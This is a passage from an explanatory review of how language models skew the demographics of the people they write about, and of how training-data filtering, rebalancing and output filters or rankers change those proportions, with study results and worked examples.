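Shieh and colleagues found too many White characters, while van der Linden and colleagues found too few White workers. This may be because van der Linden and colleagues made the models fill in an ethnicity, which may have prompted them to choose something other than White. But Amidei and colleagues also asked for race, and 99% of GPT-4o's personas were White. The direction of the skew evidently depends on the model and the task, so no single audit can show whether language models in general write about too many White people.

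### Stories from 23 models

Le Jeune and colleagues tested newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and covered many more kinds of people. They gave each model one fact about a character, such as a low income, and one of 36 situations, such as going to a job interview. The model wrote a story of about 200 words and invented all the other details. Using 79 facts, ten languages and 23 models, the researchers generated about 650,000 stories. Three language models read each story and recorded 19 attributes of its main character, including age, religion, education and occupation.

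The researchers looked for stereotypes in this material in two steps. They first tested whether two attributes, such as income and education, were associated, and kept the pair only if the association was reasonably strong. Then they looked for the combinations of values behind it, such as a low income with only a basic education. They counted a combination if it was significantly overrepresented and had a lift of at least 2, meaning it appeared at least twice as often as it would if the attributes were independent. The first step matters because 79 values can form thousands of combinations, and testing them all would produce many false alarms.

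With all ten languages pooled, the test found 784 associations. Many were unremarkable, such as children being students. To identify the harmful ones, Le Jeune and colleagues recruited 247 people in the United Kingdom. Each person rated 50 associations from 1 to 5 on whether they reinforced a harmful stereotype, and each association received about eight ratings. The researchers classified the 118 associations with a median rating of at least 4 as harmful and the other 666 as benign.

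Each model produced between 20 and 45 of the harmful associations. All 23 models put non-binary characters in the arts and creative industries disproportionately often and gave low-income characters little education. In twelve models, characters who worked in business, finance or law were Jewish far more often than other characters, with a lift of 8.8.

The count of 118 is uncertain. The link between low income and insecure work counts as harmful although its average rating was 3.0, the middle of the scale. With eight raters, one person can change the result. The count probably also misses some stereotypes. The raters were all in one country and 90% White, so they may not have recognised stereotypes that matter elsewhere. Links to large groups are also less likely to pass the lift threshold, as explained earlier, and only three models passed it for the link between women and administrative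 jobs.

When the researchers analysed each of the ten languages separately, about half of a model's harmful associations appeared in only one or two of them, so testing in English alone would have missed many. English stories tended to portray Latin American immigrants as having little education. An association between rural life and illiteracy appeared almost only in languages that the models associate with developing countries. Other associations, such as between women and administrative jobs, appeared in all ten languages.

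### Models that recognise the stereotypes they write

Le Jeune and colleagues gave the 23 models the same rating task as the human participants. The models' ratings of whether an association was harmful matched the participants' ratings in 77% of cases. Every model also rated as harmful some associations it had produced.

Rating and story writing give a model different information. The rating question described a pattern across many stories, for example that characters with low incomes had a basic education more often than other characters did. A model writing one story about a poor man who left school early has no such summary. Asking it to check that story before sending it would be another per-output check, and the story alone gives no reason to object.

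Models also consistently rated stereotypes about education, employment and income as slightly less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful, by at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale. But education, employment and income were also among the attributes with the most harmful associations, so a model that judged its own output would be most lenient about attributes where the problem was largest.

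Bai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations*, found a similar gap in earlier models. On BBQ, a standard test with questions that the given facts cannot answer, GPT-4 correctly chose "can't answer" 94% to 100% of the time, depending on the groups involved. It also showed little difference between racial groups in 70 hypothetical decisions about one person at a time, answering "yes" for 89% to 91% of people in each group.

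Bai and colleagues then adapted a test that psychologists use to detect associations people do not report. Jessica (2024), in the statistics blog post *What to make of implicit biases in LLM output?*, quotes one of the prompts, which instructs the model to write "Julia" or "Ben" after words such as "home", "wedding" and "management". A score of 1 means that the model paired every word with the stereotypical name, 0 means no association, and −1 means the exact opposite of the stereotype. For careers and the home, they report average scores of 0.76 for GPT-4 and 0.95 for Claude 3 Opus. The average across eight models and 21 topics was 0.24. Some topics, including sexuality (−0.12), had negative scores.

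These associations also predicted which of two people a model would favour in a related decision. Bai and colleagues ran GPT-4's decisions through an automatic moderation tool, which checks each output separately. The tool flagged no decisions on 20 of the 21 topics and 3% on the other. A stricter checker could have caught the word lists, since a single answer contains the whole pattern, but each decision only picks one person over another. Newer models may do better on such tests. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that reasoning before answering weakens some but not all of these associations.

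### Advice and references

There is less evidence of bias in outputs that could affect whether someone gets a job or a treatment than in stories and word lists. However, Zollo and colleagues' simulated hiring manager treated otherwise identical applicants differently depending on their names. Van der Linden and colleagues also cite a 2025 audit by Geiger and colleagues, in which ChatGPT gave women systematically different advice on salary negotiations than it gave men, a difference that no single recipient could have noticed.

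*Large language models perpetuate bias in palliative care* reports a similar test on the care of seriously ill patients. The researchers compared a model's answers to pairs of questions that gave the patient different identities. Graders judged that 91% of the pairs should have received the same answer, but in most pairs the content of the two answers differed.

That result does not yet establish bias, because the comparison needs a measure of how much answers ordinarily vary, such as the one Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues' method provides. The differences would also have to favour one group consistently. If a model recommended stronger pain relief for White patients in half of the pairs and for Black patients in the other half, its advice would be unreliable but not skewed.

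*What's in a Name?* compared job recommendation letters that ChatGPT wrote for men and women, and found statistically significant differences in language in nearly every category tested. Even a pair of prompts that the researchers expected to be neutral enough to avoid this produced considerable differences. In several categories, changing the prompt reversed the direction of the effect, so an employer who found that one prompt favoured women could not assume that another would.

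### What shared patterns say about their cause

Both large audits found the same patterns in models from different companies and countries. Van der Linden and colleagues found that three of their four models had largely the same defaults, so a designer who switched providers would get much the same imaginary people. They consider shared training text a plausible source, along with common associations between jobs and groups. In Le Jeune and colleagues' study, a quarter of the harmful associations appeared in at least half of the models. They too attribute this overlap to shared text, as well as to similar post-training methods.

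This explanation is plausible, but neither audit can confirm it because both examined only finished assistants. Companies use similar post-training methods and sometimes train on text that other companies' models wrote, so a shared pattern could have entered at several points. Van der Linden and colleagues used a single prompt and acknowledge that the models may have reacted to its wording in the same way. They can no longer test other wordings on versions that providers have retired.

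Le Jeune and colleagues used the same three models to label every story, so a bias in the labels would appear in all 23 sets of results. They checked labels by hand in English and French and found few errors, but did not check the other eight languages. They also warn that an apparent association with one attribute may be due to another. In the English stories, for example, the harmful associations with Christians seem to come from characters who are working-class Latin American immigrants and also Christian.

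Models also differ considerably in ways that shared text does not explain. Three-quarters of the harmful associations appeared in fewer than half of the models. The lift threshold exaggerates such differences, though, because a model with a lift of 1.9 counts as not having the association. Even two models from the same company can skew in opposite directions. About 60% of GPT-5.4's main characters were women, while about 60% of GPT-5 Mini's were men.

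Cao and colleagues measured how strongly several generations of one company's models linked four identity attributes (name, gender, ethnicity and sexual orientation) to social class, education, occupation and interests. Their score averages the strength of the link across all 16 pairs, where 0 means no link and anything above 1 counts as very high.

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.80 |
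| GPT-4 | 0.71 |
| GPT-4o | 0.68 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.84 |
| GPT-5 | 0.95 |

The links weakened up to GPT-4o and then became stronger than at the start. Size did not explain the change. The smallest model in the GPT-5 series scored 0.71, well below the largest, but in the GPT-4.1 series the largest model had the lowest score. Le Jeune and colleagues also detected no effect of size, and they found that models users rated more highly produced slightly more harmful associations.

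Cao and colleagues' scores may not apply to ordinary requests. Their prompt asked for 20 "diverse" profiles at a time, and they removed duplicates before counting. A model that responded more strongly to the word "diverse" might have given each identity its own distinctive occupation, which would raise the score. Even so, their results make it unlikely that the skew will fade by itself as companies release new models.

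Comparing models before and after post-training gives more direct evidence of cause. For *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 models complete sentences that began with phrases such as "We are". Nearly all of the base models produced completions that clearly favoured the speaker's group and disparaged others, but only some of the post-trained models did. That bias was therefore usually present before post-training, which may have removed it from some models. Gadhia and colleagues also found that occupational stereotypes in OLMo 3's base model survived every later stage of training. Outside researchers cannot trace the skew in Gemini's housekeepers or GPT-4's chefs this way, because Google and OpenAI have not published the base versions of those models.

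## Filtering and rebalancing the training data

A base model copies the proportions in its training text, so one way to change its output is to change the text. *How far can bias go?* (2024) reports that the base model OLMo 7B largely mirrored the gender proportions in Dolma, the open collection of text it was trained on, and wrote about too few women in most occupations. Developers already discard much of the text they collect before training, but most of their filters are applied to each document separately, so they don't remove skew between groups any more than checks on each output do.

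### How data filters work

A data filter is a program that keeps or discards each document or sentence before training. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports on language models and found eight kinds of filtering strategy, including lists of banned words, blocked websites, and classifiers for toxicity or quality. The reports on several well-known models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, mentioned none.

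The simplest filter is a word list. The makers of C4, a collection of web pages from 2019, discarded every page containing any word on a public list of obscene terms. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that this removed 8% of the pages, reducing the collection from 395 million to 365 million, and 21% of the tokens. The share of tokens was larger presumably because long pages are more likely to contain a listed word.

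A toxicity classifier scores each text, and the developer discards those above a threshold. A quality classifier learns to distinguish a trusted source, such as Wikipedia, from random web pages, and the developer discards pages that look too unlike that source. Developers now also ask language models to rate pages against a written definition of quality, as *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026) describes.

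Word lists miss hateful pages that avoid the listed words, and they catch harmless pages that use them. Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, tried to solve this with a language model's own predictions. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters on unfiltered web text, then wrote "trigger phrases", which are short statements of views they wanted to remove. One was "Working class citizens are getting their jobs taken away by illegal immigrants." For each document d, the software took an excerpt from the beginning, added a trigger phrase t, and had the model compute

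log P(t | d)

which is high if the phrase would be a likely continuation of the excerpt. A high score suggests that the document expresses similar views. The software discarded every document that scored above −4.0 on any phrase, which made the dataset 3.7% smaller.

Eleven people then read a sample and judged 9.4% of the documents proposed for removal to be harmful, compared with 0.7% of the others. Of those proposed for removal, another 83% were harmless, and 6% reported on harmful views or argued against them. The filter still made models less toxic. The score for the worst text a model produces, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.93 without filtering to 0.88 with a word list and 0.78 with both methods. Trigger phrases about sexism and homophobia found harmful text less reliably than political ones. Ngo and colleagues did not test whether the filter changed how often models put women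 or men in particular roles.

### Why removing offensive text hardly changes the proportions

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 sentences about nurses, of which 900 use "she" and 100 use "he", and 50 of the sentences are abusive. If the abuse is spread evenly, a perfect filter deletes 45 sentences that use "she" and five that use "he", so 855 of the remaining 950 use "she", which is still 90%. If all 50 abusive sentences use "she", the share falls to 850 out of 950, or 89.5%. A better classifier can't lower it further, because there is no more abuse to delete.

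The association between nurses and women comes mostly from harmless sentences, such as "The nurse looked at her watch." Filtering with a trigger phrase like "Nursing is women's work" would probably find pages that argue for that view but miss the far more numerous pages on which a nurse happens to be a woman.

Measurements on real web text show similarly small changes. Stranisci and Hardmeier took five samples from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and used a database of notable people to identify about 128,000 mentions of people in each. They then applied seven filters. The table combines their figures for people of Western and post-colonial origin.

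| Filter | Men's mentions removed | Women's mentions removed | Women's share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 21.5% |
| C4's word list | 2.2% | 4.0% | 21.2% |
| Dolma's toxicity classifier | 0.3% | 0.9% | 21.4% |
| Quality classifier (Wikipedia) | 15% | 12% | 22.1% |
| Quality classifier (pages popular on Reddit) | 44% | 33% | 24.7% |

The word list removed mentions of women at nearly twice the rate of mentions of men, but it removed so few of either that women's share fell by only 0.3 percentage points. The largest change came from a quality classifier that was not designed to affect gender. The classifier also did little to remove harmful text, keeping 69% of the sentences that other filters had flagged, compared with 55% of all sentences.

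Trhlik, Caines and Buttery (2026) found some evidence in *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* that removing toxic text reduces bias. They trained small models from scratch on about 100 million words, in which 3.4% of the sentences were toxic or hateful. Deleting those sentences clearly lowered the models' scores on two stereotype tests, CrowS-Pairs and StereoSet, while deleting the same number of other sentences did not lower them as much. But these tests measure which of two sentences a model prefers, and a model can prefer fewer stereotypes without making a larger share of the nurses in its stories male. The experiment could not measure the share of men and women among characters, because its models fill in missing words and do not write stories.

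Trhlik and colleagues had a large language model rewrite the toxic sentences politely while keeping their meaning, but bias fell surprisingly little. They suggest that the large model introduced its own biases. Another possibility is that the rewritten sentences still linked the same groups with the same roles.

### Skew that filters add

Filters can also create skew that the original text did not have. Dodge and colleagues used a classifier to estimate the dialect of each page in C4. The word list had removed 42% of the pages in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. This left 58% of the African American English pages and 93.8% of the White-aligned English pages, so the ratio of the first group to the second fell by 38%.

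Filtering was also more likely to remove pages that mentioned sexual orientation than pages that mentioned race or ethnicity. In a sample of removed pages, 22% of those containing "lesbian" and 36% of those containing "gay" were neither offensive nor sexual, and several discussed subjects such as same-sex marriage. Removing such pages can change how a model portrays gay people, which is group-level skew. When filtering removes pages written in a dialect, the main effect is that the model becomes worse at understanding people who use it, as with Gopher and tweets.

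More recent filters have a similar problem with dialect. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested 16 automatic filters and found that 13 were more likely to remove African American Language than mainstream White English. African American Language made up 0.18% of documents in RedPajama-v2, which has had little filtering, and 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only highly educational pages. These collections differ in other ways too, so filtering may not explain the whole difference.

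The dialect figures are uncertain because both studies relied on the same classifier, which was trained on tweets. When Deas and colleagues asked native speakers to check C4 pages, the speakers found features of African American Language in only 23% of those with the classifier's highest confidence scores. Many of the others were lists of search terms or rappers' names. Some of the apparent loss of dialect may therefore be a loss of pages about hip hop.

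*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) compared four training-data filters on sentences that at least one of them had flagged. C4's word list flagged 61% of the sentences that mentioned women and 47% of those that mentioned men. For transgender and cisgender people, the figures were 77% and 49%. The other three filters, including two classifiers, flagged sentences mentioning women and men at almost the same rate. These percentages leave out sentences that no filter flagged, so they don't measure how much of the text about each group is removed. They do suggest that the word list is the main source of the difference among the four filters, and that replacing it with a classifier could remove much of that difference.

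Two students read 500 sentences for Stranisci and colleagues and would have kept 88.5% of those the filters flagged. The figure may be lower for ordinary web text, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

In 2022, OpenAI found this effect in its image generator DALL·E 2. *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company removed violent and sexual pictures from the training data. Given the prompt "a ceo", a test model drew more men than women before the filtering and almost only men after it. The filtering had made the word "woman" 14% less frequent in the captions and "man" 6% less frequent. OpenAI suspected that the original data showed women in sexualised contexts more often than men, and that the classifier used for filtering might also be biased. The *DALL·E 3 System Card* later gave the same two explanations.

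To correct the shift caused by filtering, OpenAI gave more weight in training to the kinds of picture removed most often. Its example starts with equal numbers of cats and dogs. A filter removes half of the cats and three-quarters of the dogs, so cats make up two-thirds of the remaining pictures. Counting each remaining dog twice restores the balance.

Real pictures don't come with such convenient labels, so OpenAI trained another classifier to estimate whether a picture came from the unfiltered or the filtered collection. The weight of a picture x was

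w(x) = P(unfiltered | x) / P(filtered | x)

If the classifier gave a picture an 80% chance of coming from the unfiltered collection, the picture's weight was 0.8/0.2, or 4. The company deliberately used a weak classifier that could recognise broad types of picture but not the filter's exact rule. A classifier that could detect the exact rule would give every surviving picture the same weight, since all of them had passed the filter, so reweighting would not change the proportions.

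The weights reduced the changes in the frequency of "woman" and "man" to about 1%. But they were meant to match the original collection, in which most chief executives were already men, so they corrected only the skew that the filter had added.

### Deleting, weighting and swapping

Developers can use similar methods to reach a target distribution of their own. The most obvious is to delete sentences until the groups are equal in number. If the training text has 900 sentences about female nurses and 100 about male nurses, the developer randomly deletes 800 of the 900 about women. This is the same rule as keeping one in nine harmless stories about women, but applied once, to the training text. The model then can't learn anything else about nurses, hospitals or English from those 800 sentences.

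Weighting keeps all the text. If each sentence with "he" counts nine times, the total penalty for giving "she" a probability of q is

−900 × ln(q) − 9 × 100 × ln(1 − q)

which is lowest at q = 0.5. However, 100 sentences now have as much influence as 900. By a standard formula for weighted samples, the thousand sentences provide about as much information as 360 equally weighted ones, which is still more than the 200 left after deletion. If 30 of the 100 male nurses happen to be in the army, the model will learn that male nurses are often soldiers, and no weight on gender can correct that. Counting a sentence nine times is also much like repeating it nine times, and OpenAI found that its image models mostly memorised pictures that had many near-copies in the training data.

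Swapping gendered words, which researchers call counterfactual data augmentation, avoids some of these problems. *Exploring and Mitigating Gender Bias in Encoder-Based Transformer Models* (2025) gives the example of turning "the guy programmed at his computer" into "the woman programmed at her computer" and training on both sentences. If a developer adds a mirrored copy of all 1,000 nurse sentences, the data will have 1,000 sentences with "she" and 1,000 with "he". The shares are equal whatever they were before, so the developer doesn't have to count them, and the same program corrects every occupation at once. The data also describes female and male nurses as having the same workplaces and personalities, because every description of one now exists for the other.

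*Context-Aware Counterfactual Data Augmentation for Gender Bias Mitigation in Language Models* (Parihar, Parde and colleagues, 2026) describes two variants. In the first, the developer continues training on only the swapped sentences. In the nurse example, women would then be 10% of the nurses in the new text, which might offset what the model had already learned or overcorrect it. In the second, the software swaps each sentence with some probability and keeps only one version. With a probability of one half, the shares are about equal and the text does not grow.

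Trhlik and colleagues added mirrored copies to the training text, making it 59% larger, and trained a model from scratch. The model learned some aspects of language more slowly at first but nearly caught up, and its scores on the stereotype tests no longer rose as they had in ordinary training. Adding the same number of randomly chosen duplicates slowed learning just as much but reduced bias only slightly, so most of the reduction came from the swapping itself. Bias fell further when another language model randomly changed references to gender and race throughout the text. This method also slightly improved the trained model's general performance, perhaps because the rewriting tidied up poor sentences.

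### Where these methods fail

Deleting or weighting texts works only if a program can identify which group each text is about. Many sentences about nurses don't indicate gender, and fewer still indicate race, religion or sexual orientation. Stranisci and colleagues found 70,925 sentences that mentioned a gender but only 9,975 that mentioned a world region, and seven of the seventeen regions had fewer than 50 sentences each. A program that guesses the group from names or dialect will make many mistakes, as the check on African American Language showed.

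The number of combinations also grows quickly with each added attribute. With two genders, five ethnic groups and four age ranges, there are 40 kinds of nurse, so a thousand sentences would provide an average of 25 for each. Some kinds would have no sentences, and reweighting cannot fix that. Balancing each attribute separately is easier but can hide a skew. If half the nurses are women and half are Black, the totals look equal even if every Black nurse is a woman and every White nurse is a man. A document may also mention several people, so giving more weight to a document with a male nurse may also give more weight to a male surgeon.

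Swapping gendered words can make a sentence absurd or false when gender matters to its meaning. "She was pregnant with her second child" becomes "He was pregnant with his second child", and "American women gained the vote in 1920" becomes a false claim about men. Grammar also complicates the swap, because "her" can correspond to either "his" or "him". For race or religion, there are few neat pairs of words to swap.

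Parihar and colleagues argue that crude swaps weaken a model's command of language because the new sentences differ too much from normal text. They used Llama 3 8B to rewrite each swapped sentence with more context, then discarded the rewrites that were most ambiguous to the model being trained. In tests on five small models, this reduced bias while preserving fluency better than ordinary swapping. But the rewritten text may contain Llama's skew, as with any model-written training text.

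Even correct swaps may not remove the whole association. In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) started from saved versions of a partly trained model, swapped the pronouns in later training documents that mentioned certain professions, and repeated the training on those documents. They then tested whether the model still linked pronouns more readily to stereotypical professions. They conclude that how often words occur together does not fully explain such bias. This may be partly because the model had already learned from the earlier, unedited text. It may also have inferred the gender of one profession from similar ones, as in Resnik's account of how models generalise.

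Any change to the original training data also requires training the model again. Trhlik and colleagues estimate that this takes more than 500 hours on a graphics processor for BERT, a small model from 2018, so they used substitutes that needed about 30. Today's models are far larger, so a developer can't try ten target distributions and choose the best. One model also has to serve many purposes. Tamkin and colleagues report that a participant in the 2020 meeting on GPT-3 said a general-purpose system is especially hard to correct through its training data, because people usually judge bias in relation to a particular use. Equal shares might suit a children's story but mislead someone simulating a labour market.

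Later training can undo the balance. Suppose a base model trained on rebalanced data makes exactly half its nurses women. If post-training favours stories about women as strongly as in the earlier example, where a 60/40 split became 92/8, women become 88% of the nurses. Post-training can also reduce skew. In *How far can bias go?*, the post-trained versions of OLMo 7B had different gender proportions from the base model, and the answers marked as preferred in the training data probably made them more balanced. A developer who has rebalanced the original text therefore still has to count the finished assistant's outputs.

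## Filter models that block or rank outputs

A filter model works on a language model's outputs and leaves the language model itself unchanged, unlike rebalancing the training text. It gives each output a score, such as the estimated probability that a reader would find it toxic. Developers can add a filter to a language model they did not train, and can replace the filter without retraining the language model.

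### From a score to a decision

The software can block a text that scores badly and show the user a refusal, or it can have the language model write another draft. It can also collect several drafts and return the one with the best score. Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, combined the last two methods. Their software returned the first draft with a toxicity score below 0.01. If four drafts failed, it returned the least toxic of them. Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, always generated ten drafts and returned the least toxic.

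The proportions can depend on what the software does after a classifier rejects a draft. Suppose a very bad classifier rejects every story about a female nurse, and the model makes 90% of its nurses women. If the software generates new drafts until one passes, it would deliver only stories about men. If it stops after four drafts and delivers the last one even if rejected, it would deliver a story about a woman whenever all four drafts are about women. That happens 0.9⁴ of the time, so 66% of the nurses would be women.

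Many developers now use guard models, which are language models further trained to label text as safe or unsafe. Others prompt a general-purpose model to do the same job.

### What filters do well

Filters are good at removing openly abusive text. Welbl and colleagues had their model continue each prompt 25 times and measured the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation, according to the Perspective API. Filtering reduced this share from 44% to 5% for harmless prompts and from 87% to 31% for toxic ones. The share stayed higher for toxic prompts because a filter can only choose among the drafts it gets. The filter used a different classifier from the one that measured the result, and human raters also found the filtered text less toxic.

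Slurs are the easiest hateful content for filters to catch. *Silencing Empowerment, Allowing Bigotry* (2025) reports an audit of AutoMod, the automatic chat moderator of the streaming site Twitch. On some datasets, AutoMod let through up to 94% of hateful messages, but when the researchers added slurs to these messages, it removed all of them. It also blocked up to 89.5% of harmless messages that used sensitive words to teach or encourage people.

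Recent language models depend less on slurs. In *Same Sentence, Different Construct*, Wang and Song (2026) tested four models from Chinese companies in September 2026 on HateCheck, a set of 3,728 short test sentences, including threats and expressions of contempt. Each model's accuracy, averaged over hateful and harmless sentences, was above 95%.

A filter this accurate would remove most of a skew made up of abuse, but it would leave the proportions in the nurse stories as they are because it passes stories about each group at nearly the same rate.

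### Harmless text about minorities

A filter makes a group appear less often in a model's output if it mistakes harmless text about that group for abuse. Xu and colleagues give two reasons why toxicity classifiers make this mistake. Much abuse targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in the toxic examples that a classifier learns from. The people who label the examples may also be unfamiliar with African American English and mistake it for rudeness.

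Welbl and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained on heavily filtered text. The word "gay" appeared in 30.2% of the model's continuations that the Perspective API scored above 0.5 for toxicity. Human raters judged most of the highest-scoring texts from strongly detoxified models harmless. A filter that replaced every high-scoring text would therefore have removed many harmless mentions of gay people.

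The best-known figures from Xu and colleagues concern a related method called PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to steer the model while it generates text. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model assigns lower probability to the words of a text. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on harmless tweets mentioning minorities. Their output filter used the same classifier but does not change the model's word probabilities, so they could not test it this way and instead had people compare its continuations with unfiltered ones. After openings in African American English, all the detoxified models, including the filtered one, tended to change the subject, which serves users worse but is a different problem from group-level skew.

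Welbl and colleagues did estimate how much output filtering raised the average prediction penalty on texts about different groups. The increase was small and similar for every group, between 0.09 and 0.13 per token. They warn against taking comfort from this, and prove that a filter which accepts every text with a probability of at least ε can raise the penalty per token by no more than

−ln(ε) / n

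where n is the number of tokens in the text. In the nurse example, random rejection passes one in nine stories about women. For a story of 300 tokens, the penalty can rise by at most ln(9)/300, or 0.007, although the share of women falls from 90% to 50%. Someone who wants to know what a filter does to the proportions has to count the outputs.

### False alarms in newer filters

*Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared guard models with general-purpose models on the same test items, half of them harmful. Four guard models wrongly flagged between 4% and 19% of the harmless items, while six general-purpose models averaged 33%. The worst of these six, Llama 3.1 8B from 2024, flagged 85%, including a sentence about how hard and freeing it was to come out to one's parents. Some of the harmless items were chosen to look suspicious, so these rates are probably higher than in ordinary use. Hu did not break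 the errors down by group, and a model with a low overall rate can still have a high rate for a small group.

Stranisci and colleagues ran three guard models on sentences from the web and compared the results between groups. The table shows what share of the sentences mentioning each group the guards flagged.

| Guard model | Transgender people | Cisgender people | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
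| Llama Guard 3 | 38.1% | 21.5% | 30.1% | 19.4% |
| MD-Judge | 48.1% | 33.0% | 43.3% | 31.3% |
| Qwen3Guard | 68.3% | 43.6% | 56.5% | 42.1% |

If Llama Guard 3 treated a model's stories this way, it would multiply the odds that a character is transgender rather than cisgender by 0.619/0.785, or 0.79. For women relative to men, the factor would be 0.87, which would lower the share of nurses who are women from 90% to 88.6%.

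The effect on ordinary stories is probably smaller, because the table covers only sentences that at least one training-data filter had flagged. Among 257,210 sentences from the same web pages that no data filter had flagged, the guard models flagged between 1.5% and 4.2%. The sentences about different groups also differed in content. Llama Guard 3 flagged 95.9% of the sentences mentioning Central Americans, but a list of sexual terms flagged 99.3% of those sentences, so most were probably about sex.

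Wang and Song avoided this problem by using 421 sentence templates from HateCheck and changing only the group named. In the full collection, GLM-5.3-Flash had wrongly flagged 10.4% of the harmless sentences about Black people and at most 3.6% of those about any other group. When the sentences differed only in the group, its error rate for Black people was only 3.6 percentage points above the average for the others. Most of its false alarms about Black people had been on sentences with reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups. The other gaps in false alarms also mostly shrank or disappeared. However, only 96 of the templates were harmless, so Wang and Song could easily have missed a difference of one or two percentage points.

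The clearer problem was hate that the models missed. Hy4 Preview missed hateful sentences about women 8.3 percentage points more often than the same sentences about other groups, and DeepSeek Flash 4.4 points more often. Hy4 Preview let through about 10% of the hateful sentences about women, compared with about 1.5% for the average other group. If a language model wrote equal numbers of such sentences about every group, more than six times as many would pass this filter about women as about the average other group. The filter would make the outputs less hateful overall but create a skew in favourability.

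The models' explanations suggest why. Hy4 Preview treated "I really can't stand women like you" as a personal dislike, but the same sentence about trans people as an attack on a group. Wang and Song then added HateCheck's definition of hate speech, which lists sex as a protected characteristic. The two gaps narrowed to 6.7 and 2.6 points, but neither change was statistically significant. Hy4 Preview also missed more hate against immigrants, because the definition does not mention immigration status.

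Results like these depend heavily on the filter a developer chooses. *Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) compared seven moderation systems on more than 1.3 million artificial sentences about 125 groups, and found that the systems scored identical sentences very differently, especially for certain groups. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) found that commercial moderation services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to detect hate speech. Replacing one filter with another can therefore change which groups appear less often in the outputs, even if the new filter is equally accurate overall.

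### Choosing the best of several drafts

Differences in score that are too small to affect a filter with a threshold can still decide which output a ranker returns. Suppose a classifier gives every story with a gay character a toxicity score of 0.02 and every other story 0.01. A filter that blocks scores above 0.5 would pass them all. Software that returns the lowest-scoring of ten drafts would return a story with a gay character only if all ten drafts had one. If the model writes such a character in one draft in ten, this would happen once in ten billion requests.

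Rankers that score quality have the same effect if they prefer the typical version of a story. Suppose 60% of a model's drafts are of the typical kind, and the software returns the best of four. If the typical kind always ranks first, another kind appears only when all four drafts are of that other kind, so the typical share is

1 − 0.4⁴ = 0.974

or about 97%. It does not matter whether the typical stories score far higher or only slightly higher, as long as they always come first. If they always came last, their share would fall to 0.6⁴, or 13%.

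In practice, scores also depend on plot and style, so a slight preference for the typical story does not decide every choice. The table shows a hypothetical ranker that picks the typical story in a given share of direct comparisons and chooses among four drafts with the same relative odds.

| Typical story wins a direct comparison | Typical share among delivered stories |
|---|---|
| 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 67% |
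| 70% | 74% |
| 90% | 89% |
| 100% | 97% |

A preference that holds in only six comparisons in ten therefore adds seven percentage points. Nobody reading the delivered stories would notice, because the ranker rated each one at least as high as the drafts it replaced.

### BiasFilter

A ranker can also score fairness directly. In *BiasFilter*, Cheng, Chen and colleagues (2025) had five language models respond to 6,000 prompts that mentioned people of a particular age, gender, race or religion. GPT-4 scored the responses for stereotyping, and the researchers paired the most biased response to each prompt with the least biased. They kept pairs whose scores differed by at least 15 points, had people check them, and trained a reward model on the remaining 4,195. The reward model scores an unfinished text by adding up how much training raised or lowered each token's log probability, giving more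 weight to earlier tokens.

BiasFilter intervenes while the language model is still writing. In the main tests, responses could be up to 512 tokens long, and it scored them every 128 tokens. Each time, it compared up to eight candidates, kept the best four and let the language model continue them. At the end, it returned the candidate with the highest score. BiasFilter could therefore discard a stereotype in the first few sentences before it shaped the rest of the text.

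On most tests, this reduced bias more than the six existing methods Cheng and colleagues compared it with. When Llama 3 8B continued texts about gender, its average bias score, as judged by GPT-4, fell from 15.8 to 9.3, and GPT-4o's fell from 10.4 to 6.7. But in conversations about age, Llama 3 8B's score hardly improved, falling from 19.4 to 19.1. In longer dialogues, the share rated as biased fell from 83.6% to 16.4% for Mistral 7B on one task, but stayed at 88.5% for Llama 2 7B on another. The text generally remained as fluent and varied as before. GPT-4 had also labelled the training pairs, so some of the improvement in the scores it gave may come from the reward model learning GPT-4's particular judgements.

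Cheng and colleagues did not test whether BiasFilter changes how often a model writes about women or men when the prompt names neither. Their prompts already name a group, and their bias measures score one response or dialogue at a time. They also counted a higher average regard for the people described as an improvement, but if regard rose equally for every group, the difference between groups would stay the same.

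A fairness ranker could even overcorrect, because it is trained to pick the better story, not to produce the right share of each kind. Suppose it always scores a story about a male nurse slightly higher than one about a female nurse, as less stereotypical, and chooses from eight complete drafts. If 90% of the model's nurses are women, at least one of the eight drafts is about a man 57% of the time, so 57% of the delivered nurses would be men. If half the model's nurses were already men, the ranker would raise their share to 99.6%.

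### Filters that judge a batch

A filter can steer outputs toward particular proportions if it evaluates them together. It needs a log of past outputs or a batch of drafts, a detector that identifies the relevant attribute in each text, and a target distribution.

One method, a running quota, rejects drafts about women whenever their share of recent nurse stories is too far above the target. Unlike random rejection at a fixed rate, a quota adjusts automatically when the model changes.

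Software does not need a log if it chooses the nurse's gender at random, with equal odds, before each story and then requests drafts until one matches. In the nurse example, this takes an average of 5.6 drafts per story, slightly more than the five that random rejection needs.

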